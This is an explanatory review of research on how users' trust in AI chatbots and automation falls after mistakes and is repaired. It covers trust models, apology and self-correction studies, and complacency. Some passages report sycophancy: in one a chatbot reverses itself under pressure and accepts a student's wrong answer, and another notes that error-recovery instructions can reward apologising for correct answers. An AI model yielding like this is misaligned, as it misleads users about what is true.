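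Difficulty did affect what people said about AI. Participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the tasks, and their ratings changed less favourably after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on complex ones. The result is only just significant (p = 0.036) in a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

### Why do the results differ?

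A gap between people's opinions of a tool and what they will pay for it may only partly explain these results. Someone might think less of a tool that can't draw three boxes in a row and still value it at 23 cents. Anthis and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but their ratings concerned AI in general, while the bids concerned one tool. Dreyfuss and Raux's results don't fit it well, because they paid participants for accurate estimates and the parents made a real choice, although a free one. A small loss of trust can also change which of two free links people choose, as it changed their choice of forecaster in research on algorithm aversion, but it would lower a bid by only a few cents.

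Stated beliefs also do not always change more readily than behaviour. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) found that people's reported beliefs about an AI can stay the same despite repeated feedback. It suggests that the evidence may be too weak to change their answers, or that they may get tired of answering.

Familiarity with AI seems a more promising explanation. Only 24% of the participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment on ChatGPT's maths had ever used AI, and fewer than 40% of the parents in the parenting experiment had. People with so little experience would have had to rely on what they knew about humans. Before the parenting experiment, Raux had predicted that the effect would be weaker among people familiar with AI. Anthis and colleagues found something similar in an exploratory analysis. Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid roughly ten cents less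 after five errors on simple diagrams than after five errors on complex ones. Those who read or watched more showed no significant difference. The researchers corrected for making many such comparisons, but the result still needs to be replicated. If it holds, mistakes on easy tasks should reduce trust less as more people learn that AI makes them.

Anthis and colleagues emphasise how clearly users can see what a tool is good at. A pocket calculator is nothing like a person, yet people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do. In the diagram experiment, the errors were all at one end of the difficulty range. Participants saw the diagrams in order of complexity and then got a summary of the results, so they could learn the pattern fairly easily. Parents who saw Dewey confuse car seats with baby food could not tell which question it would misunderstand next. Anthis and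 colleagues propose testing whether predictability matters by linking errors to something obscure, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or by making them random.

"Easy" may also have meant different things in the two sets of experiments. Most adults couldn't solve the hardest maths problems, but almost anybody could draw a diagram with seven boxes in a few minutes. It is odd for a tool to fail on three boxes and succeed on seven, but seven boxes still isn't a task people find difficult. Participants could also blame the written instructions for a bad diagram, whereas a wrong answer to a maths problem was clearly ChatGPT's fault.

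These explanations could all be true, but the difference in bids is too imprecise to show that there is much to explain. Familiarity has the most direct support. A better test would show experienced and inexperienced users the same failures on easy and hard tasks, include a group that sees no errors, and collect both estimates and bids for the same tool.

### Easy mistakes are easier to notice

Researchers had seen a similar effect in older kinds of automation. In two experiments, people searched for targets with help from an automated aid. The aid made mistakes on easy trials for one group and only on difficult trials for another. On difficult trials, where people most needed help, the first group trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more than the second group did. As a result, the first group performed worse overall.

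*Learning From the Slips of Others* suggests that mistakes stand out more when operators can easily do the task themselves, which is a simpler explanation than projection. Its experiment recorded the brain activity of 19 people as they watched algorithms do a simple task. A signal associated with noticing an error was stronger after mistakes by an algorithm that was right 90% of the time than after mistakes by one that was right 60% of the time. This supports the idea that unexpected errors attract attention, but the experiment did not compare easy tasks with hard ones.

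Dreyfuss and Raux told participants whether each answer was right, so people noticing easy mistakes more often can't explain their results on maths problems. Noticing probably matters a good deal in ordinary use, where nobody marks a chatbot's answers. Suppose a chatbot makes ten hard mistakes for every two easy ones, and a user catches both easy mistakes but only one hard one. Two thirds of the mistakes she knows about are easy, so they would account for most of her lost trust even if each one lowered it no more than a hard one. Fixing only the easy mistakes would reduce the mistakes she sees by two thirds, even though it would reduce the total by only a sixth.

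## Is the loss a jump in belief or a gradual decline that crosses a threshold?

The traveller may have left because trust collapsed, or because it declined slowly until a search engine looked like the better choice. In most experiments that track trust from trial to trial, it changes in small steps, which favours a slow decline. But those experiments mostly used systems that failed often, and a first mistake after a long period without errors could affect trust differently.

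### Keeping a tally

The simplest possibility is that users keep a rough count of good and bad answers. Suppose a user trusts the AI as if she had seen 19 good answers and one bad one, so she expects 95% of answers to be good. Another mistake makes the count 19 and 2, which lowers her expectation to 90.5%. Statisticians write the first belief as Beta(19, 1), after the beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion. Larger numbers represent a more settled belief. Beta(190, 10) also has an average of 95%, but one mistake lowers it only to 94.5%.

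Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model of this kind for trust in robots:

trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

Each success adds *u* to *α*, and each failure adds *v* to *β*. The starting values of *α* and *β* reflect the person's attitude to automation in general. If *v* is larger than *u*, trust settles below the robot's true reliability. For example, if *v* is twice *u*, trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time settles at about 82%.

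In this model, a mistake lowers trust less as the user gains experience. If *u* and *v* are both 1 and a user starts from Beta(1, 1), her trust after ten good answers is 92%, and one mistake lowers it by 7 percentage points. After forty good answers, her trust is 98%, and one mistake lowers it by 2 points. For her trust to fall from 98% to 50%, the traveller would have to count the error about seasickness tablets as forty separate mistakes.

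The model also reproduces the effect of starting near the top of the scale. At Beta(19, 1), a failure lowers trust by 4.5 points, while a success raises it by only 0.2. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that trust fell more after failures than it rose after successes. It notes that successes far outnumbered failures in the earlier studies with this result. In one, operators met only two failures in 50 trials.

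Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task. Four drones helped them detect threats and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions of trust were off by 0.072 on average, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. However, it received a new trust rating from each person every ten trials, so it never had to predict far ahead. When it received a rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085.

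The model counts all failures equally, so it has trouble accounting for the effect of severe ones. In the driving simulator described earlier, trust fell by about a third after the car swerved. Someone with a Beta(19, 1) belief would have to count the swerve as roughly nine ordinary failures to lose that much trust. That weight might be reasonable for a dangerous failure, but the model doesn't explain it.

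### Changing one's mind about the system

A user may instead be deciding whether the chatbot is reliable or unreliable. Suppose she thinks there is a 95% chance that it gets 1% of questions wrong, and a 5% chance that it gets 30% wrong. Out of 10,000 such chatbots, 9,500 would be reliable and 500 unreliable. If each answered one question, the reliable ones would make 95 mistakes and the unreliable ones 150. So if her chatbot makes a mistake, the chance that it is unreliable rises from 5% to 61%.

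| What she sees | Belief that the chatbot is reliable | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 95% | 98% |
| One mistake | 39% | 81% |
| One mistake, then one good answer | 47% | 84% |
| One mistake, then two good answers | 56% | 86% |
| Two mistakes | 2% | 71% |

If she needs to expect at least 85% accuracy to use the chatbot, she stops after one mistake. Two good answers would bring her back, and about ten would restore her original belief. Her trust does jump here, and the jump is rational, as it is after a failure on an easy task. A second mistake lowers her trust less than the first, and later ones barely lower it, because 70% accuracy is the worst she considers possible. The trust of a user with all-or-none beliefs would fall further, since the other possibility she considers is that the chatbot is broken.

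The traveller's forty good answers create a problem for this explanation. A chatbot that errs 30% of the time would get forty answers right in a row less than once in a million attempts. If she had checked every answer, she would have all but ruled out an error rate that high, and one mistake would not have made it plausible again.

But she probably didn't check every answer. Suppose she began undecided, with a 50% chance on each idea, and would notice only a quarter of any mistakes. An unreliable chatbot would give forty answers without a visible mistake about 4% of the time, and a reliable one about 90% of the time. After forty apparently good answers, she would be about 95% sure that hers was reliable, which is where the example began. One visible mistake would again lower the accuracy she expected by about 16 points. **A long record of good answers can therefore leave trust fragile if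 the user could not check most of them.** Recovery would also be slower, because raising her expected accuracy back above 85% would take about six more answers without a visible mistake, rather than two she knew to be right.

The earlier answers would also tell her less if the company had replaced the model or if she had never asked about geography before.

### A small change that flips a choice

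The 85% limit in this example depends on what else the user could do. Lee and Moray found that operators of industrial automation tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than their own manual control. The traveller's alternative is to find a train herself with a search engine. If she expects the chatbot to be right 86% of the time and herself 85% of the time, a two-point drop in trust is enough to make her switch, much as a modest fall in confidence was enough for many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants.

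A user's trust could have been declining for weeks before she leaves over a mistake. *Modeling trust dynamics in conversational AI* describes a computer simulation in which trust rises at first, then levels off or declines, partly because the user's emotional response wears off. This can happen without any change in the chatbot's performance. The simulation illustrates how a user might leave over a mistake that she would have ignored in her first week, though it can't show that real users behave this way.

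Self-confidence can also change. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* argues that it is probably not independent of trust, and Williams, in *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, models the two as influencing each other. Spotting an absurd answer could raise the traveller's opinion of her own judgement and lower her opinion of the chatbot, and both changes would narrow the gap between the two.

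Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, turned the comparison into a model of repeated choices. At each step, the operator forms a belief about how capable the automation is, and trust moves part of the way towards that belief:

new trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × current belief + random variation

Self-confidence follows the same rule. The operator's preference for automatic control is trust minus self-confidence. An operator using automatic control switches to manual only when this preference falls below −*θ*, and switches back only when it rises above *θ*. The model therefore has two sources of inertia, the lag of trust behind belief and the threshold for switching.

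Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials. Faults in either automatic or manual control grew larger as the trials went on. Within a trial, people used automatic control almost all the time or hardly at all. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in reliance across the four conditions. In one condition, removing the margin *θ* made the simulated operators switch constantly, and the fit fell to 6%. A very large margin made them stick with their first choice, and the fit fell to 4%. This suggests that people need a margin. But Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings to fit the same data, so it would probably predict new operators less well.

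Inertia makes it less likely that a user will leave after one mistake. In the example with two ideas about the chatbot, the user's belief fell from 98% to 81%. If *s* is 0.5, the value Gao and Lee used, her trust falls only to 89%. If the next few answers are good, her trust falls no lower than about 86%, which is still above the 85% limit. But once a user has left, the margin makes it harder to return. Suppose her trust follows her belief immediately, but she stops using the chatbot when her trust falls below 85% and resumes only when it rises above 91%. She would then need five good answers to return, rather than two.

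In Gao and Lee's simulations, the chance of using automation followed an S-shaped curve as the gap between trust and self-confidence changed. Where the curve was steepest, a change of 0.1 in the gap shifted that chance by about 13 percentage points. Lee and See warn that reliance is often a matter of degree. The traveller could keep using the chatbot for emails, stop asking it about trains, and check its visa advice more carefully.

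Omodara's (2025) thesis, *Trust Repair Strategies in Conversational Search*, proposes a "dual-threshold" model of the collapse of trust in financial chatbots and looks for limits to how much error customers will tolerate. Finding such a limit would be useful to a bank, but it would not show what causes the collapse, because a customer who counts mistakes will also leave eventually if the mistakes continue.

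### Why a user who leaves may stay away

In the earlier example, two good answers after the mistake would bring the user back, but once she has left she doesn't see them. This can produce hysteresis even if she would readily revise her low opinion given new evidence.

In Gao and Lee's model, how soon people return to automation after a fault depends on whether they can watch it work without relying on it. Air traffic controllers can see how a radar performs even when they don't act on its information, whereas office workers can judge a photocopier's automatic sorting only by using it. Given the same faults, simulated users abandoned both kinds of automation equally quickly but returned sooner to the kind they could still observe. Gao and Lee suggest that this could explain why trust in an automatic pump didn't fully recover in one experiment, while participants in other studies resumed using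 automation without delay. However, they offered this explanation after the results were known, and the studies also differed in other ways.

A chatbot is mostly like the photocopier, though people can also learn about it from each other. *TIP* (2023) models trust in teams of people and robots. In its model, a person who hears how much a teammate trusts a robot compares that with their own trust and adjusts their own. A colleague's praise might therefore bring the traveller back to the chatbot, and a colleague's complaint could put off someone who has never seen it make a mistake.

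A user's trust may also change with time alone. Gao and Lee assume that people who get no new information drift back towards their initial belief. A user whose trust depended only on evidence would not do this. If people who stopped using a chatbot and heard nothing more about it came to trust it more over several months, that would support their assumption.

But leaving can also make the alternative more attractive. In the data Gao and Lee used, operators' self-confidence rose considerably when they took manual control during automation faults. After a month of using a search engine, the traveller may have become better at finding trains herself, so the chatbot would have to be better than before for her to return to it.

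### Cusps, networks and quantum-like models

Some models make sudden collapse a basic feature of trust. The cusp model comes from a branch of mathematics that studies how smooth changes in conditions can cause abrupt changes in behaviour. One version is:

rate of change of trust = *a* + *b* × trust − trust³

A trust level of zero is neutral, *a* is how strongly the evidence favours the system, and *b* is how strongly the user's current attitude reinforces itself. If *b* is 3 and the evidence slowly gets worse, trust declines smoothly from 2 to 1 as *a* falls from 2 to −2. If *a* falls any further, trust drops to about −2 and stays negative until *a* rises above 2.

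This produces both a sudden loss and hysteresis, even if the user still sees every answer. To test it, researchers would need to measure *a* and *b* separately from trust, since otherwise they could choose values to fit almost any jump. Guo and Yang did not fit a cusp to their trial-by-trial ratings, and neither did the later studies that used similar models, so their results can't show whether a cusp would fit better than a simpler explanation, such as a margin before switching.

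Network models can produce similar jumps in groups. *Sudden Trust Collapse in Networked Societies* (da Gama Batista, Bouchaud and Challet, 2014) tries to explain events such as the 2008 freeze in lending between banks. In its simulations, the trustworthiness of each bank, firm or person depends partly on its partners' trustworthiness and falls further if it has recently fallen. Partners then cut their ties, which lowers trust again. Over a range of conditions, the network can settle into either a well-connected, confident state or a sparse, distrustful one, and small networks can jump between the two without a major outside shock. This might describe a company whose staff abandon a chatbot as complaints spread, but it doesn't explain why one person leaves after a private conversation.

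Quantum-like models use mathematics from quantum physics without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer. They assume that people have no definite opinion until asked for one. *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (van der Meer, Hoyte and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 34 people judged whether faces were real or computer-generated, then saw the verdict of a simulated AI that agreed with them at random 75% of the time. They rated the AI's reliability after each of 20 blocks of 28 faces. In the model, agreement shifts a person's many possible ratings upwards, disagreement shifts them downwards, and answering the question briefly fixes the rating.

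The model fitted the ratings reasonably well, but it had four adjustable settings per person and restarted close to that person's latest rating after every block. Van der Meer and colleagues judged it by its average error, which does not show that it predicts better than an ordinary random walk or than simply assuming people will repeat their last rating. The model's most distinctive implication is that asking people about trust changes how their trust develops, which researchers could test by asking some people often and others rarely.

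### How to tell the mechanisms apart

The simpler mechanisms make different predictions about a first mistake:

| Mechanism | Trust after one mistake | Use after one mistake | What brings the user back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tally | Falls slightly, and less after a longer record | Usually continues | A run of good answers |
| Two ideas about the system | Can fall sharply | May stop | A few good answers, if the user sees them |
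| Comparison with self-confidence | May fall only slightly | Stops if the two were close | A small rise in trust, or a worse alternative |
| Margin before switching | May fall only slightly | Continues until the gap is large | A larger rise in trust than the fall that caused the switch |

An experiment could distinguish a jump in belief from a gradual decline that crosses a threshold. After every answer, people would estimate how many of the chatbot's next 20 answers will be right, then choose between the chatbot and a search engine for the next question, with the amount they are paid depending on the result. If a mistake makes someone switch to the search engine while their estimate barely moves, a threshold on behaviour is the better explanation. If the estimate drops by four to six answers at once, their belief has jumped.

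The researchers could also make the search engine slower for half of the participants. Those participants should be less likely to leave after a mistake, even if their estimates fall just as much. The researchers could also vary how many good answers come before the mistake and whether participants can check them. A tally predicts that a longer record always gives more protection, while the calculation with unnoticed errors predicts that it gives much less protection if participants could not check the answers.

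After people stop using the chatbot, half of them could still be shown its answers. If that half returns once accuracy is back to the level at which they left, while the others stay away, then the others stayed away because they lacked evidence that it had improved. If the people shown the answers still wait until accuracy is higher than that, a margin or a cusp is more likely. Their estimates should recover before their use does if there is a margin, but should stay low while they stay away if there is a cusp.

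All of this requires looking at each person separately, with statistical tests for a break in a series of ratings.

### What happens from one trial to the next

The existing data favour gradual change. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, a study of AI that recognises pills, describes three common findings in earlier research: trust depends strongly on its level a moment before, failures affect it more than successes do, and it stabilises with experience. Kaneko and Yamada (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation*, used people's two most recent levels of trust, along with performance and other information, to predict whether they would trust an AI too much at the next step. In a simulated drone task, the predictions were right 90% of the time, compared with 57–59% for standard time-series models. This shows that trust is fairly predictable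 in the short term, but it does not rule out occasional jumps.

First impressions seem to affect trust more than a simple tally of right and wrong advice would allow. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) had 80 people judge whether images contained more orange or blue, with advice from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants learned the right answer after every trial. By the end, both groups had seen the aid give correct advice 225 times, so a tally would have brought their trust close together. But the group that began with an accurate aid trusted it more throughout. Neither group's trust clearly followed the changes in accuracy, though a study of this size could have missed modest changes.

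An earlier version without feedback also raises doubts about the comparison between trust and self-confidence. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had 80 people answer before seeing the aid's advice. Average trust and self-confidence stayed about the same throughout, but people became more willing to change their answers as the aid improved and less willing as it got worse. If reliance depended only on those two general attitudes, it should have stayed about the same too.

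One possible explanation is that people were more confident on some images than on others. A more accurate aid disagrees mostly when the person's first answer is wrong, which is also when the person is likely to be unsure. People might therefore change their answers more often without trusting the aid any more than before. If so, they may still compare the aid with themselves, but separately for each image. The researchers measured self-confidence only every ten trials, so their data can't show whether this explanation is correct.

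Individual differences may matter as much as the mechanism. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, had 130 people complete 100 trials with a threat detector that was right 62–70% of the time. After each trial, participants learned whether it had been right and rated their trust. The researchers then fitted a version of Guo and Yang's model to each person and sorted people into three groups:

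| Type | People | Average weight of a success | Average weight of a failure | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 0.057 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 0.064 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.243 |

The Bayesian decision makers changed their trust gradually. With the group's average settings, a single failure at the start would lower trust from 0.644 to 0.640. Disbelievers had low trust throughout, and by their average settings a failure counted about 15 times as much as a success. They followed the detector without checking on 18% of trials, compared with 42% for the Bayesian group. Oscillators' trust swung widely, and the detector's successes and failures did not explain the swings well.

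Guo and Yang had found the same types among their 39 participants. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues also found them in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), among 45 people searching a simulated town with advice from a drone. In that study, oscillators were also more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers. Chung and Yang describe a study that divided people differently, into a sceptical group and a confident group whose trust started higher, fell more slowly and recovered better.

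It is still hard to predict how a given person will react. Chung and Yang's best method used seven personal characteristics, including extraversion and expectations of automation, and was right for 70% of the people they tested it on. But 70% of all their participants were Bayesian decision makers, so guessing that type for everyone would be about as accurate overall. All-or-none beliefs did not differ significantly between the types.

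These groups do not show how many people lose trust suddenly, because the researchers sorted people by their average trust and by how badly the gradual model fitted them. Someone who trusted the detector for 60 trials and then lost all trust at once would fit badly and could end up among the oscillators. Someone who did the same after five trials could look like a disbeliever. Both might resemble the traveller more than the 91 people whose trust changed gradually do. Chung and Yang's data contain 100 ratings from each participant, so looking for single, lasting drops would not require a new experiment. But the data still couldn't show what happens after forty good answers in a row, because a detector that is wrong about a third of the time almost never has such a streak.

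## What restores trust after a mistake, and is the restored trust deserved?

Trust repair is anything a system says or does that raises trust again after a mistake. Suppose the traveller reopens the chatbot a week after it recommended seasickness tablets for Graz. It could answer her next questions well, apologise or explain itself, correct the mistake, or let her adjust its answers. Any of these might raise her trust, but some would neither make the chatbot more reliable nor show her how reliable it is.

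### Good answers after a bad one

The simplest way to restore trust is to perform well again. In the driving simulator, trust recovered fully once the car drove reliably, without any apology. Visible improvement may increase trust further. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Pareek and colleagues on AI-assisted decisions, in which updating the model raised trust above its initial level.

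Trust that recovers through good performance is mostly deserved, because it follows evidence of reliability, at least if users can check the answers. But this recovery takes time and only happens if people keep using the system, whereas an apology reaches the user while she is still in the conversation.

### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023)) lists four common verbal repairs.

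A chatbot can try to restore trust by apologising, explaining the cause of its mistake, denying blame or shifting it to someone else, or promising to do better. It could tell the traveller that it was sorry, that it had confused Graz with a port, that a travel website was at fault, or that it would get geography right in future.

Most experiments on these repairs used robots, and their results conflict. In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three robot studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not. A later meta-analysis of 22 studies that compared repairs with no repair also found that apologies don't always work, according to *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025).

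Some of the variation may depend on what people think caused the failure. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues had people follow a virtual human or robot through a simulated military mission. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the error repaired people's views of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining the choice repaired only their view of its ability. By the same logic, trust should be harder to regain for a chatbot that recommended a bad hotel because the hotel had paid for the recommendation than for one that had misread a map.

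Denial looks like the worst way to respond to a mistake. *Alexa, how can I trust you again?* (Harris, 2023) found, using written scenarios, that people considered the cause of an AI's failure more stable, meaning more likely to produce the same failure again, if the AI denied wrongdoing than if it apologised. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) notes that denial can even be worse than making no attempt to repair trust.

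*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of apologies from language models. In this preregistered experiment, 162 people saw short conversations in which a fictional user pointed out a chatbot's mistake. They then chose between apologies of three kinds, two at a time. The rote apology said only "I'm sorry", the empathic one described how the mistake might affect people, and the explanatory one gave a cause. The same successful correction followed all three.

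| Mistake | Cause given in the explanatory apology | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time for a booking | The chatbot had not allowed for the time zone | Explanatory, then empathic, then rote |
| Stereotyped career advice for a woman | Bias in the training data | Empathic, with no clear difference between the other two |
| A reference to an article that doesn't exist | The chatbot follows patterns in its training data and does not verify its answers | No clear preference |

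Explanatory apologies were the most popular overall, but some participants saw the explanation for the career advice as an excuse. The experiment measured preferences, and participants didn't use the chatbot afterwards, so it can't show whether the preferred apologies would increase later reliance. It also didn't test having the chatbot correct the mistake without apologising.

### When a chatbot corrects itself

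Sen and Lee's own experiment, from June 2026, compared three ways of correcting a mistake. They recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly social chatbot that used GPT-4o for small talk. Drew made a false claim about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, a third of the people received a correction from Drew, a third from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third from a webpage. All the participants then rated Drew on seven-point scales.

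| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by about the same amount, but people trusted Drew roughly 0.8 points more when it had corrected itself, a medium-sized difference. The test statistics imply that the analysis covered only 102 of the 120 people. One participant who heard the correction from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been friendly "to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me".

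Sen and Lee's data support the claim that self-correction left Drew more credible than correction by someone else did. They don't support the paper's broader conclusion that self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility, because nobody rated Drew before the mistake and every group encountered both a mistake and a correction. Trust could have fallen in all three groups, and some participants in the self-correction group said theirs had not fully returned.

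In a study of real-world use, Ammari and colleagues found that use of ChatGPT rose more in the week after it apologised than after any other type of message. With other message types held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in apologies was associated with about 31 more interactions the next week, compared with about 18 for the next strongest predictor, questions about applying a theory. The researchers treat an acknowledged repair as a positive surprise and call the satisfaction it brings "repair gratification".

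Workload could explain the link between apologies and continued use. Students probably receive more apologies when they are working hard with ChatGPT, for example before a deadline, and the same deadline could keep them busy the next week. The count also includes apologies that came without a correction. In one debugging conversation of 91 turns, ChatGPT apologised in 15 of them without producing a working fix, and the student gave up.

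### Letting people adjust the output

People may also accept an imperfect system more readily if they have some control over its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict students' percentiles on a maths test, using either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. They told participants that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

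The amount of control hardly mattered. In another study, 47% of participants chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, and 68% chose it when they could move each forecast by just two percentiles. An adjustment that small makes little difference to a forecast that is typically off by 17.5 percentiles.

Those participants chose before they had used the model. A further study of 818 people came closer to testing whether trust can be repaired. Participants made ten forecasts with the model and then learned how far off they were. Those who had to accept the model's forecasts became less satisfied and less confident, while those who could adjust them did not, even though their results were no better. Afterwards, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to use the model with no adjustments, compared with 12% of the others.

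Greater reliance was appropriate here because the model forecast better than most people. In the second round, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, while those who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9. But the option to adjust might also make a poor model more attractive, and Dietvorst and colleagues did not test a poor model. Being able to adjust an answer also helps less with a chatbot's factual mistakes, because the traveller can't fix a mistake she hasn't noticed, and a small change may not be enough. Changing a few words can improve a draft email, but it wouldn't fix a sea crossing to Graz.

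### Does repair keep working?

Verbal repairs seem to become less effective after repeated mistakes. In a 2023 robot experiment by Esterwood and Robert, apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after three violations. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that the robot kept making mistakes, so people may not have had time to recover before the next one. Sen and Lee tested only one mistake, so their experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot's fifth self-correction would still help.

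Promises are a particularly risky way to repair trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* describes research in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler repairs. Compensating people for the harm may have a more lasting effect. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly violated people's trust and then tried to repair it, and compensation worked best.

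It makes sense for a chatbot's words to lose their effect after repeated mistakes, and it would be more worrying if they didn't. When the chatbot first promises to be more careful with geography, the traveller can't tell whether the promise means anything, but by the third wrong route she can see that it doesn't.

Trust also doesn't always need to return to its earlier level. The traveller had not checked most of the chatbot's forty answers, so she may have trusted it too much before the mistake. If so, she would be trusting it too much again if her trust fully recovered.

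### When is the restored trust deserved?

An apology can change a user's trust without changing how reliable the next answer will be. It could still be evidence of reliability if reliable chatbots apologised more often than unreliable ones. In the earlier example, one mistake lowered the user's belief that her chatbot was reliable from 95% to 39%. If both kinds of chatbot apologise whenever a user complains, an apology should leave her belief at 39%.

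Suppose the chatbot corrects the mistake before she notices it, and that reliable chatbots do this 60% of the time and unreliable ones 20%. Out of 1,000 chatbots that have made a mistake, 390 would be reliable and 610 unreliable. About 234 of the reliable ones and 122 of the unreliable ones would correct themselves, so her belief that the chatbot is reliable should rise from 39% to 66%. Unprompted self-correction can therefore justify some renewed trust. But Sen and Lee scripted both Drew's mistake and its correction, so the correction didn't show that Drew could catch other errors. A company could win the same trust with a chatbot that rarely catches its real mistakes.

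Apologies that follow a complaint are weaker evidence that a chatbot deserves renewed trust, particularly if it gives way to everyone. In one of the student conversations, ChatGPT reversed itself three times under pressure and finally agreed with the student's wrong answer. In *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, Hill, Owen and Hough (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 instructions for recovering from errors, then told it that its answer was wrong whether or not it was. AI judges gave its replies 77% of the available points, compared with 49% for replies without the instructions. None of the nine criteria covered whether the new answer was correct, so a chatbot could score well by apologising for a right answer. The study had no human participants and did not measure users' trust.

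A repair improves appropriate reliance when it helps the user predict where the system will fail. Suppose again that a chatbot gets 98% of emails and 60% of timetables right, and that the traveller has 30 emails to write and 10 trains to look up. The table shows the expected results of three reactions to a mistake about trains, assuming she catches every wrong timetable she checks.

| Her reaction | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
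|---|---|---|
| An apology restores her trust in everything | 4.6 | 0 |
| She stops using the chatbot | 0 | 35.4 |
| An explanation leads her to check only the timetables | 0.6 | 0 |

The general apology restores overreliance on timetables. The explanation costs her ten checks but lets her keep using the chatbot for emails.

Real explanations can restore trust even when a system doesn't deserve it. In the three studies of *The role of trust in automation reliance*, people looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust and reliance, which could correct underreliance on a good aid but also encourage overreliance on a bad one. To rely on a system appropriately, users need to be able to tell when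 it is about to fail, as well as know why it fails.

An AI can also restore trust by blaming its mistake on something else. *When Robots Say No* describes a robot navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which explanations that blamed external factors repaired trust best. Such an explanation helps a traveller decide what to check if a travel website actually supplied the wrong route, but it leads her to check the wrong thing if the chatbot invented the route.

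The apology users prefer may not be the one that helps them most. Of the three explanations in Ashktorab and colleagues' experiment, the one about the invented article was arguably the most useful, because it gave people a reason to check every reference. Yet participants did not clearly prefer it to a simple "I'm sorry". Across the three scenarios, about 7% of those who rejected an explanatory apology said the explanation made the chatbot less credible. That may be the right conclusion about a chatbot that invents references, but a company that chose its apologies by popularity would have little reason to keep an explanation that warns users about the problem.

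## Do sudden losses of trust help or hinder appropriate reliance and oversight?

Whether a sudden loss of trust helps depends on how reliable the system really is. Suppose that checking an answer takes a user 10 units of time and effort, and that acting on a wrong answer sets her back 100. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 10% of answers are wrong. In the earlier example of a user deciding whether her chatbot was reliable, one mistake raised the error rate she expected from 2% to 19%, so she would go from checking nothing to checking everything.

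| True error rate | Cost per answer without checking | Cost per answer with checking | Effect of losing trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 10 | Saves 5 |
| 4% | 4 | 10 | Wastes 6 |

In both cases, the user has the same experience, reacts the same way, and ends up with a new estimate that is too high. But if the true rate is 15%, she is right that it is above the 10% threshold.

The example assumes that she catches every error she checks for and treats all answers alike. Changing either assumption changes how much a loss of trust can help.

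### Breaking the habit of not checking

The main argument for the benefit of losing trust is that it interrupts complacency, which is monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. According to Merritt and colleagues, complacency is more likely when a system is very reliable and other tasks compete for the operator's attention. An operator who looks away from a reliable system notices failures later, even though looking away may be sensible.

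Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested whether an early failure keeps people alert. They had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed each fault and repaired it once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Students could first check the diagnosis against the system's readings. The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half the students. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

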